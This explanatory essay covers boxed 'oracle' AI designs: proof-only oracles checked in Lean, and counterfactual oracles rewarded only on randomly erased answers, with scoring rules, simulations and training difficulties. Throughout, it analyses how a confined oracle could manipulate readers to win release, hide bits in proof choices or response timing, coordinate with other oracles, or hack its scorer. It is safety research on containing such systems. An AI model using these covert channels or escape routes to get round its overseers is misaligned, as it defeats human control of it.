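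Formal proofs extend this idea to much of mathematics. In a formal proof, every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking a proof often takes much less work than finding one, as Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. A proof-only oracle would use this difference by having a powerful, untrusted system search for the proof and a small, trusted program decide whether to accept it.

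Sarma and Hay don't propose this design themselves. They study mathematical oracles as components that a larger AI system might consult, and worry that the larger system could exploit errors in these components to manipulate its user. Their main examples are computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas without proving that the results are correct. When they asked one such system for the integral of xⁿ, it returned xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is right unless n = −1, when the formula divides by zero and the integral is ln x.

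Proof checkers are stricter than computer algebra systems but often worse at routine algebra, so researchers have combined the two. In one case, they proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The theorem prover Isabelle organised the proof by induction, and the algebra system Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵. Neither program could have completed the proof alone. But if the prover accepts the algebra without checking it, an error there can undermine the whole proof. Sarma and Hay describe another system, HOLCAS, in which the prover verifies every simplification.

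Lean is the best-known language for formal proofs in recent AI work. A Lean file can use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and it can also add new axioms. The operators of a proof-only oracle would have to forbid both. With these restrictions, a reader can trust a theorem without trusting the oracle that proved it.

The reader still has to trust the checker, and a very capable oracle might find a flaw in it. Running two independently written checkers would help, because a false proof would have to get past both.

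### Matching the formal statement to the question

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses what the questioner meant. Suppose someone asks whether the equation x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It has none, but if the questioner forgets to write "positive", the oracle can offer x = y = z = 0 and the checker will accept it. An oracle that searches for any answer that passes the check is likely to find mistakes like this.

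Errors in formal statements are a familiar problem. *Formal Conjectures*, an online library of conjectures written in Lean, encourages contributors to correct "misformalisations".

A more difficult case began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of modern physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. This is one hostile critic's reading, but if it is correct, the code could be free of errors and still not answer the prize question.

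People therefore have to read the formal statement themselves, along with the definitions it uses. This is easy for the equation above, hard for Yang–Mills theory, and harder still for questions about physical systems. An oracle might prove that a program never sends data over a network, but the proof applies only to a mathematical model of the computer. If the model leaves out some way for the hardware to transmit data, the proof doesn't cover it.

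### Messages hidden in valid proofs

A theorem usually has many proofs, and the oracle chooses which one to send. If it can choose among 1,024 valid proofs, its choice can carry ten bits, as much as the message from the two colluding oracles.

Real proofs offer far more choice than this. Ten steps that don't depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to encode about 22 bits. If the oracle can also choose between two names for each of 100 variables, it gains another 100 bits. It could even write comments in plain English. The checker accepts all these versions because the differences don't affect whether the proof is valid.

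A program could delete the comments, rename the variables and put the steps in a standard order. This would remove the easiest hiding places, but the oracle could still choose between different arguments. A proof can also contain more than its readers expect. In December 2026, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reported that outside researchers had found the solution to a harder problem in mathematical work by an OpenAI system, but only after the work was published. Readers could miss an unwelcome addition just as easily.

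The strictest solution is for nobody to read the proof. The checker could run inside the box, display only "proved", "disproved" or "no answer", and then delete the proof. If the checker works, this low-bandwidth oracle can't give a false verdict, but it can withhold a true one. When it has found a proof, it can choose between "proved" and "no answer", so its reply carries up to one bit. The operators can't tell whether it failed to find a proof or decided not to send one. They should also display the result at a fixed time, because the oracle could otherwise send a signal by varying how long it takes to answer.

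Deleting the proof is a serious loss in mathematics, where people often want to understand why a theorem is true. It matters less when they only need to know whether something is true, such as whether a chip design meets its specification. Sarma and Hay note that engineers already use theorem provers to verify hardware, because mistakes can lead to expensive recalls.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

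AI systems now produce enough mathematics for us to see how much of it machine checking can cover in practice. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not present the model as a confined oracle, and it published ordinary written papers as well as Lean code.

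Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 had been checked in Lean and 216 had not. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science traces the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports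 that he is concerned specifically about the results that have no Lean version.

In August, OpenAI had published a much smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the model formalised the argument for every result in Lean. In 2017, Sarma and Hay wrote that formal proofs were often harder to construct than even the most rigorous ordinary ones. AI has clearly made the work easier, but the October release suggests that formal proofs still lag behind written ones when a model produces hundreds of results.

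A proof-only oracle would have to withhold everything the checker had not accepted. This rule would have held back more than half of the main results in the October release, and if Sutherland is right, most of them were correct or fixable. That is a substantial loss, although the operators could release each result later if the model formalised it.

People should also choose the questions, because an oracle that chose its own theorems could convey information through its choices even if every proof were valid. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, came up with some of the questions. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

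Another difficulty is that a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)².

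Bastounis and colleagues found more technical mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and therefore proves a weaker result. They claim only that the Lean code fails to confirm the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

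The papers therefore still need ordinary peer review. Any explanation that a proof-only oracle gave in ordinary language would be unrestricted text that no checker had approved. Its operators would have to withhold the explanation, even if it were useful, or accept the same risk of manipulation as with any other free-text answer.

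## Erasing answers at random: the counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, earns a reward only when a random event, called an erasure event, hides its answer from everyone. It needs no list of approved answers because it has nothing to gain from anyone reading its answer. Erasure events are rare, so people still read most of its answers.

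Suppose an investor wants to know how much profit a company will make this year. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The investor sends the question into the box.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure, written ε, might be 1 in 100.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle zero reward and shut it down. Only then does the investor read the answer.
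5. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the company reports its profit, and then scores the answer and rewards the oracle.

In step 4, the oracle receives its reward of zero before the investor reads the answer, so nothing the investor does can increase that reward. The output e from the escape model therefore no longer raises the oracle's reward, because e leads to release only if someone reads it, and by then the episode has ended. If the answer is erased, no one reads e, and it is just a bad forecast.

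### Why the oracle answers as if nobody will read it

Write F for the quantity the investor asks about, o for the oracle's answer and E for the erasure event. Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let S(F, o) be the score for answering o when the true value turns out to be F. The oracle's reward is then

R = I_E × S(F, o)

The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, so its expected value is

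P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E)

where E( … | E) means the expected value given that the erasure happens. The oracle can't influence the random device, so P(E) is the same for every answer. It therefore chooses o to maximise the expected score in the case where nobody reads o. In that case o can't affect F, which is exactly the condition a proper scoring rule needs. With a rule designed for averages, the best answer is

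o = E(F | E)

This is the profit the oracle expects if nobody reads its forecast.

This argument does not depend on the size of ε. Suppose a good forecast scores 1 and e scores 0. If ε is 1 in 100, the good forecast has an expected reward of 0.01 and e has 0. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the expected rewards are 0.001 and 0, and a perfect maximiser still prefers the good forecast. However, a system that has to learn from its rewards would learn more slowly with a smaller ε, because it would receive fewer rewards.

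### Scoring a numerical answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a whole family of scoring rules that work here:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

The function g can be any strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph always bends upwards, and g′ is its slope. Geometrically, the score is the height at F of the straight line tangent to the graph of g at o.

This picture also shows why the rule rewards honesty. Because the line is straight, the expected score is the line's height at E(F | E), the average value of F given E. A strictly convex graph lies above every line that touches it, except at the point of contact. The expected score therefore can't exceed g(E(F | E)), and it reaches that value only if the line touches the graph there, that is, if o equals E(F | E).

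For g(o) = o², the slope is 2o, and the score becomes

o² + 2o(F − o) = 2oF − o² = F² − (F − o)²

If the oracle expects an average profit of 6, answering 6 has an expected score of 2 × 6 × 6 − 36 = 36, while answering 5 or 7 has an expected score of 35. The score is F² minus the squared error, (F − o)², and the oracle can't change F² when nobody reads its answer.

Using this rule on published answers would be a mistake, because an accurate forecast scores 36 when the profit is 6 and 100 when it is 10. An oracle that could raise profits by publishing high forecasts would have a strong incentive to do so.

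The rule also rewards reporting the average, which may not be the most likely value. If a company is equally likely to make a profit of 0 or 12, the best answer is 6, even though the company cannot make that profit. An investor who cares about the risk that the company makes nothing should ask for the probability of that instead. The same rule works, with F equal to 1 if the company makes nothing and 0 otherwise.

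### Forecasts for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a simulation in which a neural network forecasts the profits of 26 companies and publishing a forecast changes the profit. For one company, a well-trained counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6, which is what the company would make if the oracle published nothing. People react to the published forecast, and the company makes 7.8. The forecast is wrong about the actual profit, but the oracle correctly predicted what it was rewarded for predicting, the profit if nothing were published.

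A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed true after publication. All these numbers fit a simple rule, in which the profit after publication is

0.7 × (profit without publication) + 0.6 × (forecast)

For this company, that is 4.2 + 0.6o. A forecast of 6 gives 7.8, and a forecast of 10.5 gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would forecast 10.5. If the operators instead scored published forecasts with the rule 2oF − o², the reward would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows with o, so the oracle would name the largest number it could.

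The simulation tracks the network's error in both situations. As the network learns from erased forecasts, its error on them should fall towards zero. Its error on published forecasts can't do the same. Under the rule above, a perfectly trained oracle forecasts F and the published profit is 1.3F, so the error is 0.3F. If the 26 companies' profits without publication are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, the average of F² is 212.5, and the mean squared error is

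0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1

The typical error is therefore about 4.4, which is large for profits between 0 and 25. More training would not reduce it, because the network already gives the best possible answer for the unread case. An investor who knew how the market reacts could correct each forecast by multiplying it by 1.3, but one who didn't could easily mistake a forecast of 6 for a prediction of what would actually happen.

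Armstrong later compared the counterfactual oracle with other designs in another simulation. The oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and publishing the forecast shifts the average outcome. He made one output near 2.5 a cheat, which gets a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking the human. A simple learner that averaged past outcomes and ignored its own influence did badly. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, a fixed point where the outcomes varied so much that its average squared error was 16. In the other runs it got stuck at −5. Another oracle tried 101 different values and then kept using the most successful one, which was the cheat.

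The counterfactual oracle in this simulation had one answer in ten erased and learned only from the erased ones. It used the same simple averaging method as the first learner, but its forecasts quickly converged to 1, the average outcome when nobody saw a forecast. The cheat didn't help it, because an erased output can't trick anyone. But its published forecasts were again wrong, because on Armstrong's response curve, publishing a forecast of 1 gives an average outcome of 2. These are toy learners, so the simulation illustrates the incentives but doesn't test how a capable oracle would behave.

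### Versions without a reward or without real erasures

The design doesn't depend on giving the oracle a goal. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) takes up the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's question of whether a simple sequence predictor could do the same job. A sequence predictor predicts the next observation from past ones. In Armstrong's version, it receives a special symbol whenever an answer is erased, and the operators always ask it for the best prediction given that symbol. This works only if, when an answer is erased, the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on what the answer was. Any leak of an erased answer breaks this condition.

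Operators could also measure the influence of such a predictor by comparing its prediction given an erasure with its prediction given no erasure. In the company example these would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap would indicate that publishing a forecast could change the profit substantially. A program should make this comparison, because anyone who reads the 10.5 is reading the kind of self-confirming forecast the design is supposed to avoid.

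*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer. No answer is actually lost, which matters if the question is urgent. But real erasures provide outcomes to check the oracle's answers against, and without them the answers are only as good as the oracle's model of a world in which nobody reads them.

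### Which questions fit

The oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, so the best questions are ones for which that world is informative. An automatic system must also be able to score the answer within a reasonable time. Forecasts of rainfall or an asteroid's path easily meet both conditions.

The counterfactual oracle can also be asked for warnings, including the bridge question that failed for the low-bandwidth oracle. If the authorities read the answer and repair the bridge, the oracle loses nothing, because it gets no reward for answers that people read. If the answer is erased, the bridge falls and the automatic system rewards the oracle for a correct warning. The operators must accept that they will occasionally destroy a warning that would have saved lives. If they keep up their ordinary inspections, the public is no worse off in those cases than without an oracle.

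To help choose between treatments A, B and C for a disease, a hospital could ask the oracle to forecast the recovery rate under each one. This is more informative than asking which treatment is best. If the forecasts are not erased, the doctors read all three and choose. If they are erased, the doctors treat patients without seeing them, and the automatic system scores the forecast for each treatment the doctors use.

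How the doctors choose treatments when the answers are erased affects what the forecasts mean. Suppose treatment A would cure 70 per cent of typical patients, but the doctors tend to give it to the sickest, of whom only 40 per cent recover. The oracle will then forecast 40 per cent for A, and doctors who read this may wrongly abandon a good treatment. If the hospital instead assigns treatments at random in those cases, as in a clinical trial, the forecasts describe comparable patients. This would be ethical only if the doctors didn't already know that one treatment was better.

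The hospital must make one random draw for all three forecasts, so that the doctors read either all of them or none. If it drew separately for each, it might erase the forecast for A while the doctors read those for B and C. The doctors might then give A only to patients for whom B and C looked unsuitable, and the score for A would depend on the forecasts they had read.

Other questions don't fit the design at all. A government can't usefully ask how the public will react to the oracle's announcement, because in the scored case there is no announcement. The automatic system would have to wait fifty years to score an answer about the next fifty years. If someone asks for a good constitution, it isn't clear what the system should measure.

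Even for a suitable question, erasing the answer may itself change what happens. The investor knows the answer was erased, and may delay a purchase or hire an analyst instead. The oracle has to predict these reactions too. They probably matter little if one investor is asking about a large company, but they could matter a lot if a government had prepared to act on the answer and didn't get one.

### Why nobody should ask again

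Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules forbid asking another oracle after an erasure, because doing so changes what both oracles are predicting.

Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. If nobody asks again, the first oracle predicts E(F | E₁), and E₁ means that nobody reads any answer. If the investor always asks a second oracle after E₁, the first oracle still predicts E(F | E₁), but in that world the investor will probably read the second oracle's answer. The first oracle therefore has to predict how people will react to it. Only the second oracle, which is scored when both answers are erased, predicts the world without any forecast:

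E(F | E₁, E₂)

The company example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of erasure. The second oracle says 6, and if people read this, the profit is 7.8. The first oracle knows that there is a 90 per cent chance of this and a 10 per cent chance that the second answer is erased too, so it says

0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62

If the investor would also consult a third oracle after two erasures, and so on, the first oracle's answer keeps rising.

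| Further oracles the investor would consult | First oracle's forecast | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
| 1 | 7.62 | 8.77 |
| 2 | 8.66 | 9.39 |
| 5 | 10.02 | 10.21 |
| 10 | 10.45 | 10.47 |

The forecasts approach the fixed point, 10.5. An investor who never gives up eventually gets a self-confirming forecast, even though each oracle is rewarded only when its own answer is erased.

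A later post on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the rule was necessary, using an example in which asking two oracles avoids a self-fulfilling prediction of failure. In the example, a person will succeed unless an oracle predicts failure. The second oracle is scored only if both answers are erased. In that case the person hears no prediction and succeeds, so the second oracle predicts success. The first oracle then predicts success too, because the person succeeds whether they hear the second oracle's answer or nothing.

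This argument seems right for a fixed number of oracles. The last oracle predicts a world without forecasts, and each earlier one builds on that prediction. The table also supports the argument, since adding one oracle moves the forecast only from 6 to 7.62. However, the argument works only if there is a last oracle, and people who badly want an answer may not stop where they said they would. The post concedes that the process might have no starting point if people could keep asking forever.

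It also concedes that allowing a limited number of repeats helps very little. With a 1 in 10 chance of erasure, an investor who may ask twice goes without an answer 1 time in 100. The investor would have the same chance of going without an answer by asking once with ε set to 1 in 100, and the oracle would then output 6.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the design, suggested a different way to permit repeated questions. The oracle could assume that all its future answers would be erased as well as the present one. Armstrong replied that this would make every answer depend on a very strange world. If the questioner asks n times, the probability that all the answers are erased is εⁿ, or one in a million for three questions with ε at 1 in 100. A person who had lost every answer would be very frustrated and might behave oddly, and the oracle would have to predict that.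 He preferred reducing ε to allowing repeated questions.

The rule is hard to follow. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that operators will probably want answers to all their questions, so they may rephrase an erased question or break it into parts. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected. An investor whose question about a company's profits is erased might innocently ask next about its tax bill, which would reveal most of the erased answer.

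Other people's oracles cause the same problem. The post imagines that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle is scored as if nobody had read its answer, but people can still read the other oracle's. The oracles therefore predict the effects of each other's forecasts, and the only stable pair of answers is a fixed point. In the company example, if erasures are very rare, both oracles will answer almost 10.5. Neither company has broken the rule against asking again. To solve the problem, they would need to share a random draw so that both answers were erased together.

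### What the design assumes

The argument requires a box that works, an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate, episodic reward, and erasures that the oracle can't predict.

The scorer replaces the human reader when the answer is erased, so it has to be much harder to influence than a person. It can be a very simple program. To score a profit forecast, it only has to store the forecast, read the actual profit from the company's accounts, and apply a formula. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai adds that people may look at the question and help to establish the outcome, as long as the oracle's answer stays isolated until the program has computed the score.

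Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical system. Making it hard to hack raises the same difficulties as building a secure box, because the oracle may be looking for a way around both. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than if people read the answer before it was scored. He seems right, since a program that subtracts two numbers can't be bribed or frightened as a person can. But Turner's objection shows that erasure can't make up for a weak box. After an erasure, the episode continues until the outcome is known, perhaps for a year, and during that time the oracle would benefit from any other way of changing the profit or the score.

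Even a scorer that can't be corrupted can reward the oracle only for predicting what the scorer measures. If the company falsifies its accounts, the oracle gets the highest reward by predicting the false figure.

Episodic reward is essential because people read nearly all the answers. Suppose instead that the oracle cares about its total reward over many questions, and that ε is 1 in 100. A perfect answer earns 1 if it is erased, so each question is worth 0.01 on average. The oracle could give a manipulative answer that scores nothing but persuades its reader to ask 100 extra easy questions, which are worth 100 × 0.01 = 1 in total. The answer has a 99 per cent chance of being read, so the expected gain is 0.99, about 99 times the 0.01 the oracle gives up on the present question.

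*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this danger for counterfactual oracles in general. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total inaccuracy would have an incentive to make people stop asking. Either could distort its description of the world where its answer goes unread to bring about that outcome in the real world.

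A commenter on *Oracle paper* made a simpler version of the objection, that an oracle could answer every question with the message that leads to its release, and someone would eventually read it. Armstrong answered that an oracle with episodic reward does not optimise for the long term. When the commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would behave well, he replied that the designers choose the reward and can, in theory, make it episodic. That answers the objection for an oracle that maximises the reward it is given, but a trained system may pursue something else. Several oracles might also coordinate without communicating, so that each benefits when people read another's answer.

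The oracle must not be able to predict whether its answer will be erased. If it knew that people would read the answer, every answer would earn zero. It would then have no incentive to manipulate the reader or to be accurate, and it might choose an answer arbitrarily. The operators should therefore make the random draw after the oracle has answered, using a device it can't observe or control.

The draw should also be unrelated to the question. Suppose a shop asks how many umbrellas it will sell tomorrow, and the operators erase the answer if it rains. The oracle will forecast sales for a rainy day, because it earns a reward only when the answer is erased. The forecast would be honest and accurate for a rainy day, but the shopkeeper would read it only on dry days, when it would be far too high.

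### An honest answer can still be dangerous to read

If these assumptions hold, the oracle has no incentive to manipulate its reader. This doesn't certify that an answer is harmless to read.

Suppose a newspaper asks for the probability of a bank run, and the oracle correctly reports a 30 per cent chance if nobody reads the forecast. The newspaper publishes the forecast, depositors panic, and the bank fails. The depositors lose their money even though the oracle didn't choose its answer to cause the run and gained nothing from it.

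The reward doesn't penalise harm to readers, because it is always zero when there are readers, but it does remove a reason to search for harmful answers. This is a substantial improvement because messages that could manipulate a careful person are probably very rare among possible messages, and an oracle is unlikely to find one by accident while forecasting a company's profit. The danger is greater if the most accurate answer is itself a persuasive text, as it could be if the oracle were asked to predict a politician's next speech.

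Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their two designs are "both safe and useful". Dai calls this wrong or misleading because several problems with predictors remain even if the erasures work as intended. The narrower claim about incentives is easier to defend, but the operators are still responsible for deciding which answers people should see.

The operators can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what the oracle sends. If the scorer checks only a number, any commentary sent with it doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no reason to make the commentary true or useful. They should delete the commentary and show the investor only the number.

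## Training on erased answers: machine-learning versions and their difficulties

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes a system that already maximises its reward. But developers would have to train such a system, and during training it would make mistakes, learn at a limited speed and perhaps end up following a different rule from the one they intended.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai translates the design into machine learning. The oracle trains only on erased answers, which nobody reads. The training is supervised, meaning that a program compares each answer with a correct one, called the label, and adjusts the oracle to reduce the difference. For a profit forecast, the label is the profit the company later reports, which the forecast must not influence. The training is also online, meaning that it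 continues as long as people use the oracle, so the oracle can adapt when the world changes. A random draw selects the training questions after the oracle has answered them.

### Why the oracle can't tell training from use

Paul Christiano had already described this kind of random selection, under the name counterfactual oversight, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He compares it with ordinary supervised learning, in which developers collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. That approach can fail if the world changes after training, or if the system relies on a coincidence in the examples. Suppose nearly every failing company in the training data had recently changed its auditor. A forecaster might learn to treat a new auditor as a sign of failure, and then raise hundreds of false alarms when a new law makes healthy companies change theirs.

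Under counterfactual oversight, the training questions are a random sample of the questions people actually ask, drawn after the oracle has answered. The oracle therefore cannot tell from a question whether its answer will be used for training, and would not know when to switch from honesty in training to manipulation in use. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the training data must also behave well on the rest.

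This guarantee is about averages, so it is weaker for rare events. Suppose an oracle gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000, and the operators erase 1 per cent of its answers. In a million questions it gives about 100 harmful answers. On average, the program scores one of them and people read the other 99.

Random selection doesn't stop an answer from affecting its own label either. In Christiano's version, a person can rate the selected answers, which would defeat the purpose of erasure because the rater would read them. Dai's version therefore still needs its separate rule about isolating the answer.

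Christiano thinks that counterfactual oversight is more than most systems need. He would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose their training examples with a cryptographic random number generator. He values it mainly because it takes fairly few resources and should keep working for very powerful systems, even if developers find something simpler in practice.

### Three reformulations

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the same design as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. In ordinary supervised learning, the reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world. If the answer can influence the world, the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

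A diagram of the counterfactual oracle shows the world twice, in what statisticians call a twin network. The answer influences the actual world. The reward depends on the answer and on the second world, where nobody reads the answer. Since the actual world has no effect on the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

The twin diagram makes the objective clear, but it doesn't explain how anyone can observe the second world. Random erasure is meant to make that possible. The diagram also describes a system that already understands the arrangement it is in, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this approach offers little insight into systems with limited reasoning or inputs designed to confuse them.

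In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman confines erasures to a planning world, which is the oracle's learned model of reality changed so that people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best describe what happens in that world and shows that answer to the real people.

The oracle has to predict the effect of a blank screen, but its records may not contain one. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when people asked about something else. If on Monday an investor asked only about rainfall, Monday's records show how a company's profits develop when nobody has a forecast of them. This works if the company makes software, but not if it grows wheat, because the rainfall forecast would then reveal something about its profits. Real erasures avoid this problem, and in Holtman's terms they are a form of exploration, in which a system tries an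 action to learn from it.

Armstrong's sequence predictor changes the design in another way, by replacing the reward with a symbol that tells the system to predict what follows an erasure. He also generalises the idea to cases where designers want a system to ignore only some of the ways it can influence an outcome. Suppose a forecast can affect a company's profit F only through b, the investors' decision to buy shares or not. Writing ∅ for silence and S(F, o) for the score of the answer o, the oracle chooses o to maximise

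Σ P(b | ∅) × E(S(F, o) | b, o)

where the sum runs over the investors' possible decisions. The first factor is the probability of each decision if the oracle says nothing. The second is the expected score of the answer once the investors have made that decision.

Suppose the company makes 10 if investors buy and 5 if they don't. They buy with probability 0.2 if they hear nothing, and with probability 0.9 if they read an optimistic forecast. Under squared error, the formula gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. If the oracle used the investors' real reaction to an optimistic forecast, it would answer 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. To estimate the 0.2, however, the oracle needs good evidence about what investors do when it says nothing.

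### Learning from one answer in a hundred

Michaël Trazzi objected in 2019 that the design assumes a nearly perfect oracle. A real one would start by guessing, and people would read most of its guesses.

One difficulty is that learning only from erased answers is slow. If an oracle needs 500 scored answers to learn to forecast well, and the operators erase 1 per cent of its answers, people have to ask it about 500 / 0.01 = 50,000 questions. The table shows how the number of questions depends on the erasure rate.

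| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 500 scored answers | Time at 100 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 days |
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 days |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | about 14 years |

The operators lose 500 answers in every case, so a lower rate only spreads the loss over more questions. They also have to wait for the outcomes, which can take up to a year for annual profits.

Trazzi was most concerned that an oracle might produce a harmful message by chance while it was still exploring. The oracle would gain nothing, but people would probably read the message. Let p be the probability that an untrained oracle's answer is harmful. With an erasure rate of ε, people read roughly 1/ε answers before the first scored one, so they can expect to read about p/ε harmful messages. If p is as large as ε, that is about one harmful message before the oracle has learned anything.

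The reply was that p, the chance that any one answer is a harmful message, is infinitesimal, and that nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such messages. If p is one in a trillion, the chance that people see a harmful message in the 49,500 answers they read at the 1 per cent rate is about 5 in 100 million. This reply is convincing for an oracle that outputs random strings or a single number, but less convincing for one built from a language model, which has learned from human writing and can already produce fluent threats and sales pitches.

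Trazzi also argued that zero reward for read answers could teach the oracle to prefer bad answers. Suppose the score is minus the squared error, so that a perfect forecast earns 0 and a sensible one might earn −4. Any answer that people read also earns 0, the same as a perfect forecast. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, a bad answer that the oracle has tried 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never having been erased. Its average reward is then 0, which is higher than that of a sensible forecast that the program has scored once.

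This problem disappears in the long run, because the zeros lower every answer's average by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Some training methods also change the system in proportion to the reward, so a reward of zero causes no change. But a learner that gets few scores may be misled for a long time. The simplest remedy is to skip the update whenever people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Dai's version does this automatically, since it never trains on answers that people read.

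According to Trazzi, this leaves a fairly ordinary arrangement: developers train a system in isolation and then use it with little further change. Trazzi is partly right, and the best approach is probably a mixture. Developers could hide and score each of the first 500 answers, then lower the erasure rate to 1 per cent. Collecting 500 scored answers at the lower rate would take about 50,000 questions. The oracle might recognise the initial phase as training, so Christiano's guarantee would apply only to the later phase.

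Continued training at a low rate corrects mistakes slowly. Dai warns that an oracle might perform very badly, possibly in a harmful way, while it adjusts to a change in the world. If a new tax makes the oracle's profit forecasts wrong and it needs 50 scored answers to correct them, people will read about 4,950 outdated forecasts in the meantime.

Christiano is more optimistic about the amount of data, and predicts on Arbital that a sophisticated learner could pick up most of what it needs from unlabelled data. But in the 50,000-question example, the oracle's developers should not use the outcomes of the 49,500 questions whose answers people read as labels, even though they will eventually know them, because those outcomes include people's reactions to the forecasts. In the company example, repeated training on such outcomes would move the forecast from 6 to 7.8 and eventually to the fixed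 point of 10.5. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* lists the loss of this information as a drawback of the design, along with the time and expense of the training.

### Predictors that fit the same data

To avoid these drawbacks, developers could train an oracle on historical records from before anyone used it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why this is risky. It distinguishes a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores the effects of its own answers, from a consequence-aware one, which takes them into account. The records contain no case in which the oracle's forecast affected the outcome, so both predictors fit them equally well and training could produce either. Their forecasts differ only when people start to read them. For the company in the earlier example, the consequence-blind predictor forecasts 6 and the consequence-aware one may forecast 10.5.

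Everitt and colleagues take a more favourable view of supervised learning. They write that a trained system keeps acting as if its answer did not affect the label, even if it does. This may be the most likely way for the system to generalise, but the training data don't guarantee it.

Even consequence-aware predictors can fit the same data while following different rules. Suppose that forecasts of 80 per cent and 30 per cent would both come true if the oracle published them. A predictor that maximises its expected score chooses 80 per cent, because its expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21. A predictor that simply reports its estimates does not favour either. The post suggests that training might favour simple reporting, because a score-maximising predictor has to do extra calculations that do not improve its score on the historical data. This is a plausible guess, but the post offers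 no experiment to support it.

Random erasure does better than historical data here, which is the strongest reason to accept the slow learning. A predictor that outputs 10.5 on the assumption that people will read the forecast will sometimes have its answer erased. The profit is then 6, the squared error is 20.25, and training corrects the predictor.

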